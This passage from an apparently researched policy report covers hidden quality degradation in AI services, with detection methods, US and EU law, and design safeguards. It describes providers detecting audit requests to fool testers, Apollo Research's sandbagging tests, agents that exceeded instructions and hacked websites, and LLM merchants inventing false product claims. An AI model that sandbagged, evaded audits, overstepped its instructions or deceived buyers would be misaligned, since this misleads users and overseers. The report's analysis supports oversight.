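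Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. The company wasn't trying to steer drivers towards another car, but an AI provider could use the same trick. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could recognize a well-known benchmark question and send it to the genuine model, while a cheaper model answered other questions. Miao and colleagues warn that a reseller might do this whenever a request looked like part of an audit. A test that sends only the letter "x" every hour would be particularly easy to recognize.

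The obvious defense is to test a service with requests that ordinary customers contribute from their real work, much as a road test checks a car in normal driving. A tester could also compare the service's answers to famous benchmark questions with its answers to reworded versions. Much better answers to the original questions would be suspicious, though the model may also have seen those questions in training. Unlike an engine's software, the software behind an online service never leaves the company's machines, so outsiders can't search it for code that recognizes tests.

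Cai and colleagues suggest running models inside a protected area of a chip that can prove to customers which model is answering them. In their trial, this reduced a busy server's token output by less than 3 percent. However, providers would have to agree to it, and customers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The method also wouldn't help if the developer had weakened the model itself.

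### Signs of purpose

Once testers have shown that quality fell, they can look for signs that a person or an optimizer lowered it to change what people chose. One example is the hypothetical chat service in which free users subscribed because of a five-second pause.

One sign of deliberate degradation is that the lower quality saves the company no money. Outsiders can sometimes check this in a physical product, as with the chip that slowed IBM's printer. With an online service, they have to infer it from timing. If replies to free users start five seconds late both at noon and at four in the morning, a deliberate timer is more likely than a queue. But models take different amounts of time to answer, so the tester needs many replies to similar questions. Personalized delays are harder to detect, because a mixture of delays across users can look like ordinary congestion. Savings also don't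 rule out a strategic motive, since a company that cuts reasoning effort to save computing power may also want to sell more upgrades.

A loss of quality is also suspicious if it falls mainly on people who are likely to switch to something more profitable. A tester could create two groups of free accounts, have one group visit the subscription page often, and compare the delays. The groups would have to use the service equally heavily, because heavy users are more likely to subscribe and more expensive to serve. Each group would also need many accounts, since companies assign users to experiments at random and two identical accounts may get different delays by chance. Even then, the test could miss delays that real customers experience, because new accounts might lack the long history that the optimizer uses to predict who will pay.

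Changing the objective gives stronger evidence. The owner of the chat service could run the optimizer again with a score that ignored subscriptions. If the optimizer then dropped the pause, the pause was probably there because of its effect on subscriptions. The owner should run the optimizer several times with each score, because optimizers try changes partly at random. A personalized system is harder to test because it might drop the pause for some users and keep it for others, leaving the average almost unchanged.

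Outsiders can rarely choose a company's objective, but they can watch for natural experiments. Suppose the chat service stopped selling subscriptions in one country and the pause disappeared only there. That would be good evidence that the pause was meant to sell subscriptions, unless the company had also added servers in that country.

Outsiders are better placed to detect degradation that comes from a model's own preferences. They can change the consequences described in a prompt, as Apollo Research did when it told models that they would lose some of their abilities if they scored high. They need to repeat each version many times, because a model can fail the same question by chance. They should also remove the account's history and stored preferences, which could change the answers for unrelated reasons. A model may still recognize the test and behave differently in ordinary work.

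The best evidence is usually in the company's own records, such as messages, settings and experiment results. For the chat service, an investigator would want to know which delays the optimizer tried, which measure it used to choose among them, and how much of the gain came from new subscriptions. Outsiders generally see such records only through a leak, a lawsuit or a legal right of access.

Records can also be misleading or incomplete. A recorded rise in subscriptions may be due to chance, so it does not prove that the pause caused it. A personalized system may have no record of a decision to slow anyone down, only a large set of weights that produces a different delay for each user. An investigator would then need to run the system with simulated users, vary how likely they are to subscribe, and check whether the delay changes.

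## What the law already forbids

No general law in the United States or the European Union stops a company from selling a product it has deliberately degraded, such as IBM's slow printer. The closest laws cover misleading customers, treating them unfairly or abusing a powerful market position.

The hypothetical chat service, whose optimizer makes free users wait five seconds for each reply, is a useful test case for these laws. No employee asked for the pause, and the company tells nobody about it.

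The company can't escape responsibility just by blaming its software. In 2024, Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about discounted fares. The tribunal called this argument remarkable and ordered the airline to pay. The harder question is whether a particular law requires the company to have known about the pause or wanted it.

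### Deception and unfairness in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC applies a separate test to each.

A company's claim, omission or conduct is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. It also doesn't have to find anyone who was misled, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) points out.

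The easiest cases involve a measurable claim. Workado, for example, advertised a tool as 98 percent accurate at telling AI-written text from human writing. Independent tests put the figure at 53 percent, according to an FTC note in the OECD's *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026). If the chat company had promised every user the fastest possible replies, the pause would make that promise false, whether a person or the AI system had chosen to add the pause.

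If the company had promised nothing about speed, the FTC would have to rely on what the company left out. The FTC could argue that free users would assume the servers were busy, and that some would not have paid if they had known the company was making them wait on purpose. That seems a reasonable case, but a court might decide that people expect free services to be slow and don't much care why.

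A practice is *unfair* if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Congress has been wary of the FTC's power to ban unfair practices since the 1970s. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) reports that the FTC proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children in 1978, and that Congress responded by curbing the agency.

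The pause costs each remaining free user only 0.20 a month, but the FTC can count a small harm to many people as substantial, and the total is about 2.3 million a year. Users can't easily avoid a harm they don't know about. The company's best defense would be that the extra subscriptions pay for the free service. That defense would be weak here, since the company already offered the service without the pause, but a company losing money might persuade a court.

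The optimizer's independence may matter more when the FTC seeks money. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not use the legal provision it had normally relied on to win refunds in court. The main remaining option for an ordinary Section 5 case requires the FTC to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That could be hard to show if the company had never heard of the pause, though the FTC could still order the company to stop.

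A more specific law can bring heavier penalties. The FTC's case over Amazon's Prime subscriptions relied partly on a 2010 statute about online subscriptions. Prime's needlessly long cancellation process is a simple example of lower quality that steers people. Joining took one or two clicks, while cancelling took six clicks through four pages with fifteen options. According to the FTC's note for the OECD, Amazon staff could cancel a subscription by phone but had to send callers back to the online process. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and up to $1.5 billion to customers.

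### The FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy

The FTC has also begun to say how it would apply the deception test to AI systems that give deliberately altered answers. President Trump ordered the agency to explain how Section 5 applies when state laws make companies alter a model's output, and on 1 July it released its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). One of the statement's main targets is a Colorado law that can make AI companies liable when customers use their products in ways that discriminate. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) warned about companies that distort answers to pursue "undisclosed ideological objectives".

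In the FTC's view, AI companies have advertised, directly or by implication, that their systems aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lists some of the FTC's evidence, including Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of its Grok model as "truth-seeking". People therefore expect an honest attempt at their question. A company that secretly gives its system some other aim could be deceiving them, but mistakes caused by the limits of the technology do not count as deception.

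The best output possible within those constraints is very close to counterfactual quality. That reasoning doesn't depend on ideology. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) quotes a broader passage about systems that companies steer "toward unexpected objectives" and away from those users set or reasonably expect. The FTC lists profit as a possible motive but considers motive irrelevant. An assistant that gave free users worse answers to sell subscriptions would therefore fit the theory just as well as one that rewrote history to suit its developer's politics.

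A company can avoid the problem by telling users about the degradation. According to PPC Land, the FTC would not accept a disclaimer hidden in the terms of service, or one shown once and afterwards found only in fine print. The further a system departs from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. By that standard, the system card paragraph announcing the hidden limit on Claude Fable 5 would probably not have been enough, at least for ordinary subscribers.

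It is less clear whether the theory covers an optimizer that nobody told to slow anything down. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, summarizes the concern as systems that companies intentionally design to pursue undisclosed objectives, "ideological or other". The chat company did not design the pause, but it chose revenue as the objective and didn't tell users. The FTC could treat that choice as intentional design.

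Some lawyers are already advising clients with that possibility in mind. Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* (2026) suggests that companies check whether their records identify competing optimization objectives, and whether their public claims about accuracy match what the model is optimized to do. The chat company could reply that everyone knows free services are meant to sell upgrades, and that a five-second delay doesn't make a correct answer less accurate. This is a fairly good defense of the delay, but it would be a poor one if an optimizer had made the answers themselves worse.

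The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) does not appear to be final. Public comments closed on 31 July, and at the end of August the Federal Register still listed it as a proposal with no effective date. Even a final version would not create new law. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) says policy statements are normally the least binding form of agency guidance. The final statement would show companies which cases the FTC wants to bring, and courts would decide whether to accept the FTC's legal theory.

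### The critics' objections

Several groups that seldom agree about regulation opposed the proposal. In joint comments, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argue that a language model has no neutral version for a developer to distort. After its initial training, a model is unsuitable for many useful tasks, so developers train it further on people's judgments about which answers are better, and every usable model is the result of such choices.

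That is a serious problem for a rule about political bias, because people will never agree on the unbiased answer to many questions. It is much less of a problem when a company has two versions of the same service and gives some people the worse one. The chat service without its pause and Fable 5 without its hidden limit are obvious baselines.

The groups also argue that the First Amendment protects developers' choices about their models' output. They compare the proposal to a rule forcing newspapers that put ideology before accuracy to carry a government-approved warning. They warn that a later FTC could use the same power against answers about climate science or vaccines. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) want the agency to withdraw the statement and return to its core work of protecting consumers.

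Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), writing for the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, make a similar argument from the FTC's history. In 2004 the agency's chairman declined to investigate whether Fox News was really "Fair and Balanced" because he could not judge the slogan without judging the news. Encyclopedias promised accuracy and impartiality for a century, and the FTC never checked their articles for bias. In TechFreedom's view, most answers from an AI system are likewise not advertising, so the agency should not police their objectivity.

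The critics still accept that the law may cover the commercial cases. Szóka and colleagues agree that product advice based on a hidden financial interest may be deceptive, as the FTC has long said about search engines that fail to label paid results. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF say the agency keeps ample authority over billing and marketing claims. Even on these narrower readings, a company would be in legal trouble if its assistant secretly favored the company's more expensive plan.

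Deliberately weak answers to ordinary questions are harder to classify. A bad essay plan is not an advertisement, even if the company made it bad to sell a subscription, and Szóka and colleagues point out that a profit motive alone does not turn speech into commercial speech. The pause raises far less of a free speech problem, because the FTC would be regulating the timing of the words rather than their content.

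Sayyed (2026), in separate comments published by TechFreedom, objects that the FTC has assumed the most important fact, which is how consumers understand the claim. The agency's own policy requires outside evidence of that understanding when a claim is only implied and its meaning isn't obvious. The objection seems right, and it raises a practical obstacle as well as a legal one. The FTC would need something like a survey asking users whether they think an assistant always tries its best, and answers might differ between free and paying users. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) adds that the draft misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means.

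The R Street Institute, which favors light regulation, shares the FTC's concern about conflicting state laws. Its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer, 2026) says the agency should deal narrowly with states that interfere with interstate commerce and avoid "algorithmic speech policing". This approach would do little about hidden degradation, since a company can weaken its product without encouragement from a state.

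### The inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC can investigate AI companies without the new statement. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed an investigation on 30 September. The companies had recently disclosed that their agents had gone beyond instructions and hacked outside websites. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the investigation began in the summer.

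In mid-October the FTC sent each company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, of more than 50 pages. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and for marketing materials. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that individuals at other AI companies received similar demands. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

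The published accounts are about safety incidents and don't mention weakened answers. Still, the marketing materials would show what the companies promised about quality, and an investigator would start a case about hidden degradation by comparing those promises with internal settings. The FTC can also use these demands before deciding to sue anyone, an option that outsiders who suspect a company don't have.

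### Lower quality in antitrust law

Antitrust law treats quality much like price, which is why Google's study of worse search results could count as evidence of monopoly power. To prove monopolization, the government must also show that the company gained or kept that power by shutting out competitors rather than by offering a better product. An American monopolist may lawfully charge a high price and, by the same logic, sell a mediocre product at the old price. If the chat company were a monopolist, its pause would be evidence against it, but would not be an offense unless it also kept rivals out.

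A company can sometimes exclude rivals by making its own product worse. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued Apple over several practices, including how iPhones exchanged messages with other phones. The department alleged that Apple kept those conversations unencrypted and their videos grainy so that people would stay with the iPhone or pressure friends to buy one. Apple denies breaking the law, and a judge allowed the case to proceed in June 2025. If the allegations are true, Apple made messaging worse for its own customers because doing so made competing phones look even worse.

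European antitrust law can reach further and could cover degradation that exploits customers without excluding competitors. Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty forbids dominant companies from abusing their position, and its examples of abuse include imposing unfair trading conditions and limiting technical development to the harm of consumers. Courts judge abuse objectively, so a regulator does not have to prove intent. But cases based on poor quality alone are rare, because authorities would have to decide how good a dominant company's product should be.

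The FTC seems to prefer consumer law for this kind of conduct. In its note for the OECD, it accepts that a deceptive subscription page could conceivably be unlawful monopolization, but says that consumer protection law may be more appropriate. That is sensible for the pause too, because a consumer case would not require months of argument about how to define the chatbot market.

### European rules for sellers and software updates

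The European Union has several laws that mention degraded quality or manipulation directly. They apply to different companies and carry very different penalties.

| Law | Whom it binds | In application since | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, amended by Directive 2024/825 | Businesses dealing with consumers | 2007; amendments since 27 September 2026 | Varies by country |
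| Digital Markets Act, Article 13(6) | Very large platforms named as gatekeepers | March 2024 for the first gatekeepers | 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat offenses |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms, except most small ones | February 2024 | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Companies that supply or use AI systems | February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
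| French Consumer Code, Article L441-2 | Whoever puts a product on the market | August 2015 | €300,000 or 5% of average turnover |

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has the widest reach, and the Italian fines on Apple and Samsung were based on it. It forbids businesses to leave out important information if doing so is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Buying a subscription to avoid a secret pause is an example of such a decision.

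A practice can be unlawful even if the business means no harm. In a 2015 case before the EU's Court of Justice, the Hungarian cable company UPC had told a customer the wrong end date for the period his bill covered. He cancelled relying on that date and had to pay for a few extra days. UPC said it had made a clerical error that affected one person and involved a trivial sum. The court held that giving him the wrong date could still be a misleading practice. On that reasoning, the chat company could not defend itself by showing that an optimizer had chosen the pause.

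Directive 2024/825 forbids businesses from withholding the fact that a software update will make a device work less well or negatively affect the use of digital content or a digital service. It adds this to a list of practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator does not have to show that the missing information changed anyone's decision. Apple's update notice of January 2017, which did not mention the slowdown, would be very hard to defend under this rule.

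Countries had to start applying the rule on 27 September 2026. Because the rule comes from a directive, it works through national laws, so consumers in a country that is late in passing one may still have to rely on the older rules. The same list now bars a business from presenting an update as necessary when it only improves features. It also bars a business from advertising a product with a feature introduced to shorten the product's life, if information about the feature is available to the business.

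Whether the rule covers AI services depends largely on what counts as an update. A phone owner installs an update and can see that it happened, while the chat company changes a setting on its own servers. The rule's purpose suggests that both should count, but a company could argue that a timer is not a software update. It could also argue that it cannot withhold a fact it does not know. Nobody at the chat company knows about the pause unless someone examines what the optimizer has done.

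A 2019 directive on digital content and services avoids part of that difficulty. A company that supplies a service over time may change it beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed only if the contract allows the change for a valid reason and the company tells the consumer. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the consumer can generally cancel without charge within 30 days. These duties depend on the change and its effects, not on the company's motive. But the right to cancel does little for someone who was never told about the change, and a free user who cancels gets no money back.

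### Gatekeepers, platforms and manipulative AI

The Digital Markets Act contains the most explicit ban on degradation. It gives users of the largest platforms, whose owners it calls gatekeepers, rights such as refusing to let the company combine their data from different services, or installing apps from outside its store. Under Article 13(6), a gatekeeper must not lower the quality of its core services for people who use those rights, or make the rights unduly difficult to use. For example, if someone stops Google from combining their search and YouTube data, Google must not slow down their searches in response. A service may get worse only as a direct result of having less data, such as when recommendations become less personal.

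This rule does apply to an optimizer that nobody told to degrade service, because it covers how the gatekeeper treats people, whatever the reason. People who refuse tracking bring in less advertising income, so a program that gave the fastest servers to the most profitable users would tend to slow service for everyone who had refused, even if it had no information about their legal protection. On finding such a practice, the European Commission can specify what the gatekeeper must do and fine it for not complying.

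It can still be hard to say what counts as degradation. In November 2024 Meta offered Europeans a free version of Facebook and Instagram with less personalized advertising, in which some ads could not be skipped for a few seconds. These ads certainly made the service less pleasant, but Meta presented them as a way to keep giving value to advertisers. The European Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 for its previous offer, which had made users choose between personalized advertising and a paid subscription.

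Article 13(6) protects only people who exercise rights listed in the Act, and the chat service's free users have not exercised any. Slowing all of them equally to sell subscriptions would therefore probably fall outside this ban, even if the service belonged to a gatekeeper.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise seriously impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Here too, the effect on users is enough for a violation. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because X let anyone pay for a blue checkmark that once meant a verified identity.

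Two limits make this article less useful than it looks. It does not apply to practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the EU's data protection law already covers, so it excludes most tricks for selling to consumers. It also applies only to services that store users' content and spread it to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces, so it does not obviously cover a chatbot that answers each person privately.

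The AI Act has no such limit on the type of service, but it sets a much higher threshold for harm. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to as a result.

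The ban could cover an optimizer that learns a manipulative technique on its own, even though its wording includes "purposefully." It applies to a system that has either the objective or the effect of distorting behavior, and under the Act's introductory text, the company need not have intended significant harm. According to the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from the rewards it receives. The optimizer would still have to be sophisticated enough to count as an AI system, which a simple A/B test might not be.

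The pause would almost certainly not meet the test of significant harm. The lawmakers recognized that harm can build up over time, but they did not have in mind losing 0.20 a month or paying 20 for a subscription the user didn't really want. The case would be much stronger against an assistant that gave a person in debt steadily worse free advice until they bought an expensive loan.

### France's offense of planned obsolescence

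France made one kind of deliberate degradation a crime in 2015, when it banned techniques that companies use with the aim of shortening a product's life to sell replacements more often. A 2021 law added the words "including software" and dropped the part about replacements. Prosecutors therefore no longer have to prove the company's motive, only that it meant to shorten the product's life. The penalties include up to two years in prison.

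Purpose is still hard to prove. The French investigation of Apple ended without a finding of planned obsolescence. Prosecutors also began investigating the printer maker Epson in 2017. Convictions seem to be very rare, if there have been any.

This law is the least suited to an optimizer. Under French law, a company is generally criminally liable only for what its governing bodies or representatives do on its behalf, and a program is neither. If a tuning program learned to drain batteries faster because that increased sales, the company would have a good defense until someone in charge found out and let it continue. The offense also concerns only a product's lifespan, so it would not cover the pause even if the chief executive had ordered it.

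### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission has been preparing another law, the Digital Fairness Act, to address manipulative interfaces, addictive design, unfair personalization and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The Commission held a public consultation from July to October 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The proposal would become law only after the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text, which usually takes well over a year.

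A future EU rule on manipulative design might fill the gap between the Digital Services Act, which leaves most consumer sales practices to older law, and the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which barely addresses interfaces. Such a rule would catch a missing "cancel" button more easily than a hidden timer, and it is unclear whether it would cover a service that is simply slower than it needs to be.

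### What these laws miss

Most of these laws are much weaker against a company that discloses what it is doing. If the chat company wrote "free replies arrive after five seconds" on its sign-up page, a deception case would be very difficult, and users could no longer claim that they couldn't avoid the harm. That is often the right result, but consumer law has no good way to distinguish a damaged version that brings in new customers from one that only makes existing customers worse off.

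Disclosing the degradation would not protect a gatekeeper that punished people for using their rights, and a dominant company in Europe could still face an abuse case. Otherwise, the law mostly leaves disclosed degradation to competition.

Small sellers escape several of these rules because of their size. An antitrust case here would require a powerful company, the Digital Markets Act covers only gatekeepers, and Article 25 generally exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A three-person business that resells access to a famous AI model and secretly swaps in a cheaper one is still bound by Section 5 and by European consumer law. But regulators are unlikely to notice the swap, and by the time one did, the business could have closed and reopened under another name.

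Many customers of AI companies are businesses, which the European consumer directives do not protect. A software firm that paid for Fable 5 and received weakened code would mostly have to rely on its contract, and the AI company that wrote the contract may have reserved the right to change the service. American law protects small firms a little more. The FTC used Section 5 against Air AI, accusing it of misleading entrepreneurs and small businesses about how much they could earn with its products.

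The main consumer laws in the United States and Europe do not require proof of intent. Intent does matter for the French offense and for some of the money the FTC can recover, and knowledge may matter for the new European rule on updates. Under those rules, when an optimizer is in charge, a manager who never asks why subscriptions rose is in a safer position than one who asks, finds the pause and keeps it, because the second manager has given prosecutors the evidence they need. Users wait just as long in either case.

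Even where intent is irrelevant, someone has to show that the company could have provided better quality and that users were misled about it. The FTC can demand records of an optimizer's experiments, but it first needs a reason to suspect a problem, and most users will blame a delay on their internet connection.

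## Rules and design limits that could prevent it

Existing laws mostly apply after somebody notices a problem. A new rule could instead require companies to disclose every deliberate reduction in quality, ban reductions that save no money, or make companies pay for the harm regardless of intent. These three options would treat the cases described so far very differently.

| Case | Duty to disclose | Ban on reductions that save nothing | Liability without proof of intent |
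|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's slow printer | IBM explains why it is slow | Forbidden | Little to pay, since buyers knew the speed |
| Five-second pause found by an optimizer | Applies once the company knows | Forbidden | Company pays |
| Hidden limit on Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic tells each affected user | Forbidden without a safety exemption | Anthropic pays |
| OpenAI's experiments with reasoning effort | OpenAI announces them | Allowed if they save computing power | OpenAI pays if answers got worse |
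| Bug that made Claude Code forgetful | Does not apply | Does not apply | Anthropic pays |

Disclosure is probably the best starting point, because it lets companies keep selling useful cheap versions. But a company can't disclose a reduction in quality that it doesn't know about, so the rule would also need to limit the optimizer and require records that outsiders can inspect.

### Telling people about it

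A useful notice would state what is worse, why, and how to avoid it. A chat company that delays free replies could write, "Free replies start after five seconds. Our servers could answer sooner, but subscribers pay to skip the wait." Users who read this would know that their internet connection isn't causing the delay. The company might also remove the delay rather than publish that explanation, which would help even users who never read notices.

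New York requires something similar for prices. Since 10 November 2025, businesses that use a customer's personal data to set a price by algorithm have had to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data," according to Regulatory Oversight's *New York Begins Enforcing Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act* (2025). The state can seek up to $1,000 per violation without proving harm, according to Fenwick's *Surveillance Pricing Under Scrutiny*. The law exempts insurers, some financial institutions and certain discounts for existing subscribers.

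The attorney general must send a cease-and-desist letter before taking further action (Proskauer, 2026). If a company can avoid the penalty by complying after it receives the letter, it has little reason to disclose anything earlier.

A fixed sentence is easy to check, but it tells shoppers only that an algorithm used their data, not whether they are paying more than other people. The EU has required online sellers to disclose automated price personalization since 2022, but its rule doesn't make them reveal the size of the price difference either. A notice that "service speed may vary" would be just as unhelpful.

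Companies can also make a notice easy to miss. In January 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, wrote to the grocery delivery company Instacart about reports that shoppers were paying different prices for identical products. According to LexBlog, she suggested that Instacart's disclosures may not have been "clear and conspicuous". Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price*, however, warns sellers that a prominent notice beside every personalized price could disrupt a carefully designed checkout.

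By March, James was supporting bills that would ban personalized pricing based on consumer data and let individuals sue, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Algorithmic and Surveillance Based Pricing in State AGs Crosshairs* (2026). She apparently thought a notice was not enough. New Jersey's governor has also backed a ban.

All these measures concern prices, so they could encourage companies to personalize quality instead. If the chat company could not charge its keenest users more, it could charge everyone 20 and impose the longest pause on the free users most likely to pay. A disclosure rule would have to cover personalized quality as well as personalized prices.

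Anthropic defended its hidden limit on Fable 5 by arguing that people can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it. This is the best argument against full disclosure. A law could allow some secrecy if the company told a regulator in advance and refunded customers who received weakened answers, but a refund would not repair a research project that had relied on those answers. Such secrecy would be hard to justify whenever an open refusal could protect the public nearly as well.

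### Banning damage that saves nothing

A ban would forbid the chat company's timer even if the company disclosed it. It would also forbid cheap versions like IBM's slow printer, which can leave the seller and every buyer better off. Some companies would respond by giving everyone the good version, but others would stop serving people who could afford only the cheap one.

The ban would be easy to get around. Instead of using a timer, the chat company could give free users too few servers. Replies at busy times would take just as long, but the ban would no longer apply because the delay would save the company a little money. Dupuit's railway companies also saved a few thousand francs by leaving off the roof. A regulator could compare the saving with the harm, but it would have to decide how much discomfort a given saving justifies.

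Most ways of weakening an AI assistant save computing power, so the ban would not have covered most of the changes users complained about in 2026. It would have covered the hidden limit on Fable 5, because Anthropic did extra work to make the model worse, but that limit also has the strongest claim to a safety exemption.

A narrower ban might work better. It could stop companies from removing a feature from existing users when the removal saves nothing, but still allow new cheap versions. Makers of student editions and trial programs would have less to object to. Companies with large free services would still oppose it because they depend on being able to change what they give away.

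### Paying for the harm

Liability without proof of intent suits optimizers because no one has to establish a program's intent. Users would have to show that the company could have supplied something better at no greater cost, and that the hidden reduction in quality caused them a loss. In the simulated repair markets, all the customers returned when experts had a duty to fix every problem, but the experts then charged high prices.

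Compensation equal to the harm may be too small to discourage a company, because many hidden reductions are never discovered. The pause brings the chat company an extra 116,400 a month and costs the remaining free users 188,800. If the company expected to pay compensation only half the time, it would pay an average of 94,400, and the pause would still be profitable. If users discovered only one such pause in ten, courts would have to award more than six times the harm to remove the profit.

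An optimizer also doesn't factor in lawsuits unless its owner includes their expected cost in the objective. Liability therefore works only if people at the company change the objective or restrict what the optimizer may do.

The main objection to liability is that it would punish honest mistakes. Anthropic would have had to pay for the bug in Claude Code, even though the bug also cost Anthropic money. That seems fair up to a point, since customers had paid for a tool that worked properly. But heavy penalties could discourage companies from publishing frank accounts of their mistakes like the one Anthropic published.

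A reasonable compromise would require refunds for unintended reductions in quality and impose much larger penalties on a company that finds one and hides it. To stop companies from choosing not to look, the law could reserve the lighter treatment for those that monitored the quality of their service.

### Limits inside the optimizer

A company can set a *quality floor*, a minimum quality that the optimizer must maintain. Suppose the chat company allows at most one second of deliberate delay, and the effects of the pause shrink in proportion. That pause would still raise monthly revenue by about 23,000, so the optimizer would use the whole second. The loss to the remaining free users would fall from 188,800 to about 39,000.

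A quality floor protects only the qualities it covers. An optimizer that could no longer slow replies might make free answers shorter or less thorough. A floor on speed would also need to be revised regularly, because a speed that seems generous one year may seem poor the next.

Adding users' losses to the objective covers more kinds of harm, but someone has to quantify those losses. The company could ask people how much money they would want in return for waiting. Their answers would depend heavily on the wording of the question, though, and the company would profit from a low estimate.

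Human approval is most useful when the optimizer needs it only for changes that make something worse. If every change needed approval, reviewers would face thousands of routine requests and probably start approving them without reading them. For each reduction in quality, the reviewer should see how large it would be, whom it would affect, how much money it would save, and how much of the financial gain would come from users upgrading.

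The rule should count the total change since a person last approved the service. Otherwise, an optimizer could gradually slow the service through changes too small to need approval. Product teams would dislike waiting for approval, and some managers wouldn't want their names on the decision. But when a named person approves a reduction in quality, an investigator can later ask that person why.

The company could also keep a small *comparison group* of randomly chosen users who get engineers' fixes but none of the optimizer's changes. These users would never get the pause, so comparing their service with everyone else's would show the full five-second delay, even if the optimizer had added it in many steps. With 1 percent of users in the group, the chat company would give up only about 1,200 a month in revenue from the pause.

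The group without the pause would also show how the pause affects subscriptions. About 200 of its 10,000 members would subscribe, compared with 260 in a similar group with the pause, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Pandora's advertising experiment suggests that companies can maintain such groups for well over a year.

Comparison groups have drawbacks too. Their members miss the optimizer's real improvements, and everyone else could reasonably ask why they are getting slower replies. The company must also measure speed, accuracy and satisfaction separately, or a better ranking of answers might hide a longer wait. Still, this is probably the best value of the four limits, because it is cheap and the company doesn't have to predict which part of the service the optimizer will make worse.

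### Penalties based on complaints

An online marketplace can't build limits into the AI agents that other companies use to sell on it, and it often can't check what those agents say about their products. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether the marketplace could use customers' complaints instead.

Each simulated market had 30 merchants, each run by a language model that rewrote a product listing every round. The products came from real catalogs. Each merchant saw some of its product's true features and could add others, true or invented. The four models were Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

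Instructions to be honest did not work well when Yang and colleagues also told models to beat their competitors. They tried six wordings of the instruction, and between 43 and 93 percent of the features the models added were false. But in CoffeeBench, one sentence forbidding fraud stopped newer models from inflating trades, so the poor results may be partly because Yang and colleagues tested older models.

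The proposed penalty, called CARP, lowers a seller's reputation whenever its complaint rate exceeds a tolerated level. The reduction is

c × (1 + λr) × (D − τ),

where D is the complaint rate, τ is the tolerated level, r is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The researchers set τ at about 7.5 percent and λ at about 3.6. A seller with a perfect reputation therefore loses 4.6 times as much for the same excess complaints as a seller with none. They made the penalty harsher for trusted sellers because buyers are less likely to question what those sellers claim.

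For example, suppose 5 percent of satisfied buyers complain by mistake and 30 percent of misled buyers complain. An honest seller has a complaint rate of 5 percent and faces no penalty. A seller that misleads half its buyers has a rate of 17.5 percent, which is 12.5 points higher. The excess complaints lower its reputation, which reduces its sales.

CARP outperformed the study's five other penalties on a measure combining harm to buyers with sales lost by honest sellers. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 91 percent under a strong flat penalty and 96 percent under three standard reputation systems.

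However, the penalty alone barely changed how much the models lied. They lied less only when the researchers added a note to the merchant's instructions after its reputation fell, a technique called SPARC. When the note was kept for later rounds, the share of false features fell by about 60 percentage points in the two open models, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two, compared with merchants that got a neutral note and no penalty.

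Yang and colleagues describe this as self-interested honesty, because the note refers only to reputation and sales. That may be too generous, since the note also includes a warning that the merchant's latest change is hurting it and advice to reverse the change. The model may simply be following that advice. A marketplace also can't force sellers to give their own agents such a note, though a seller that was losing money might choose to.

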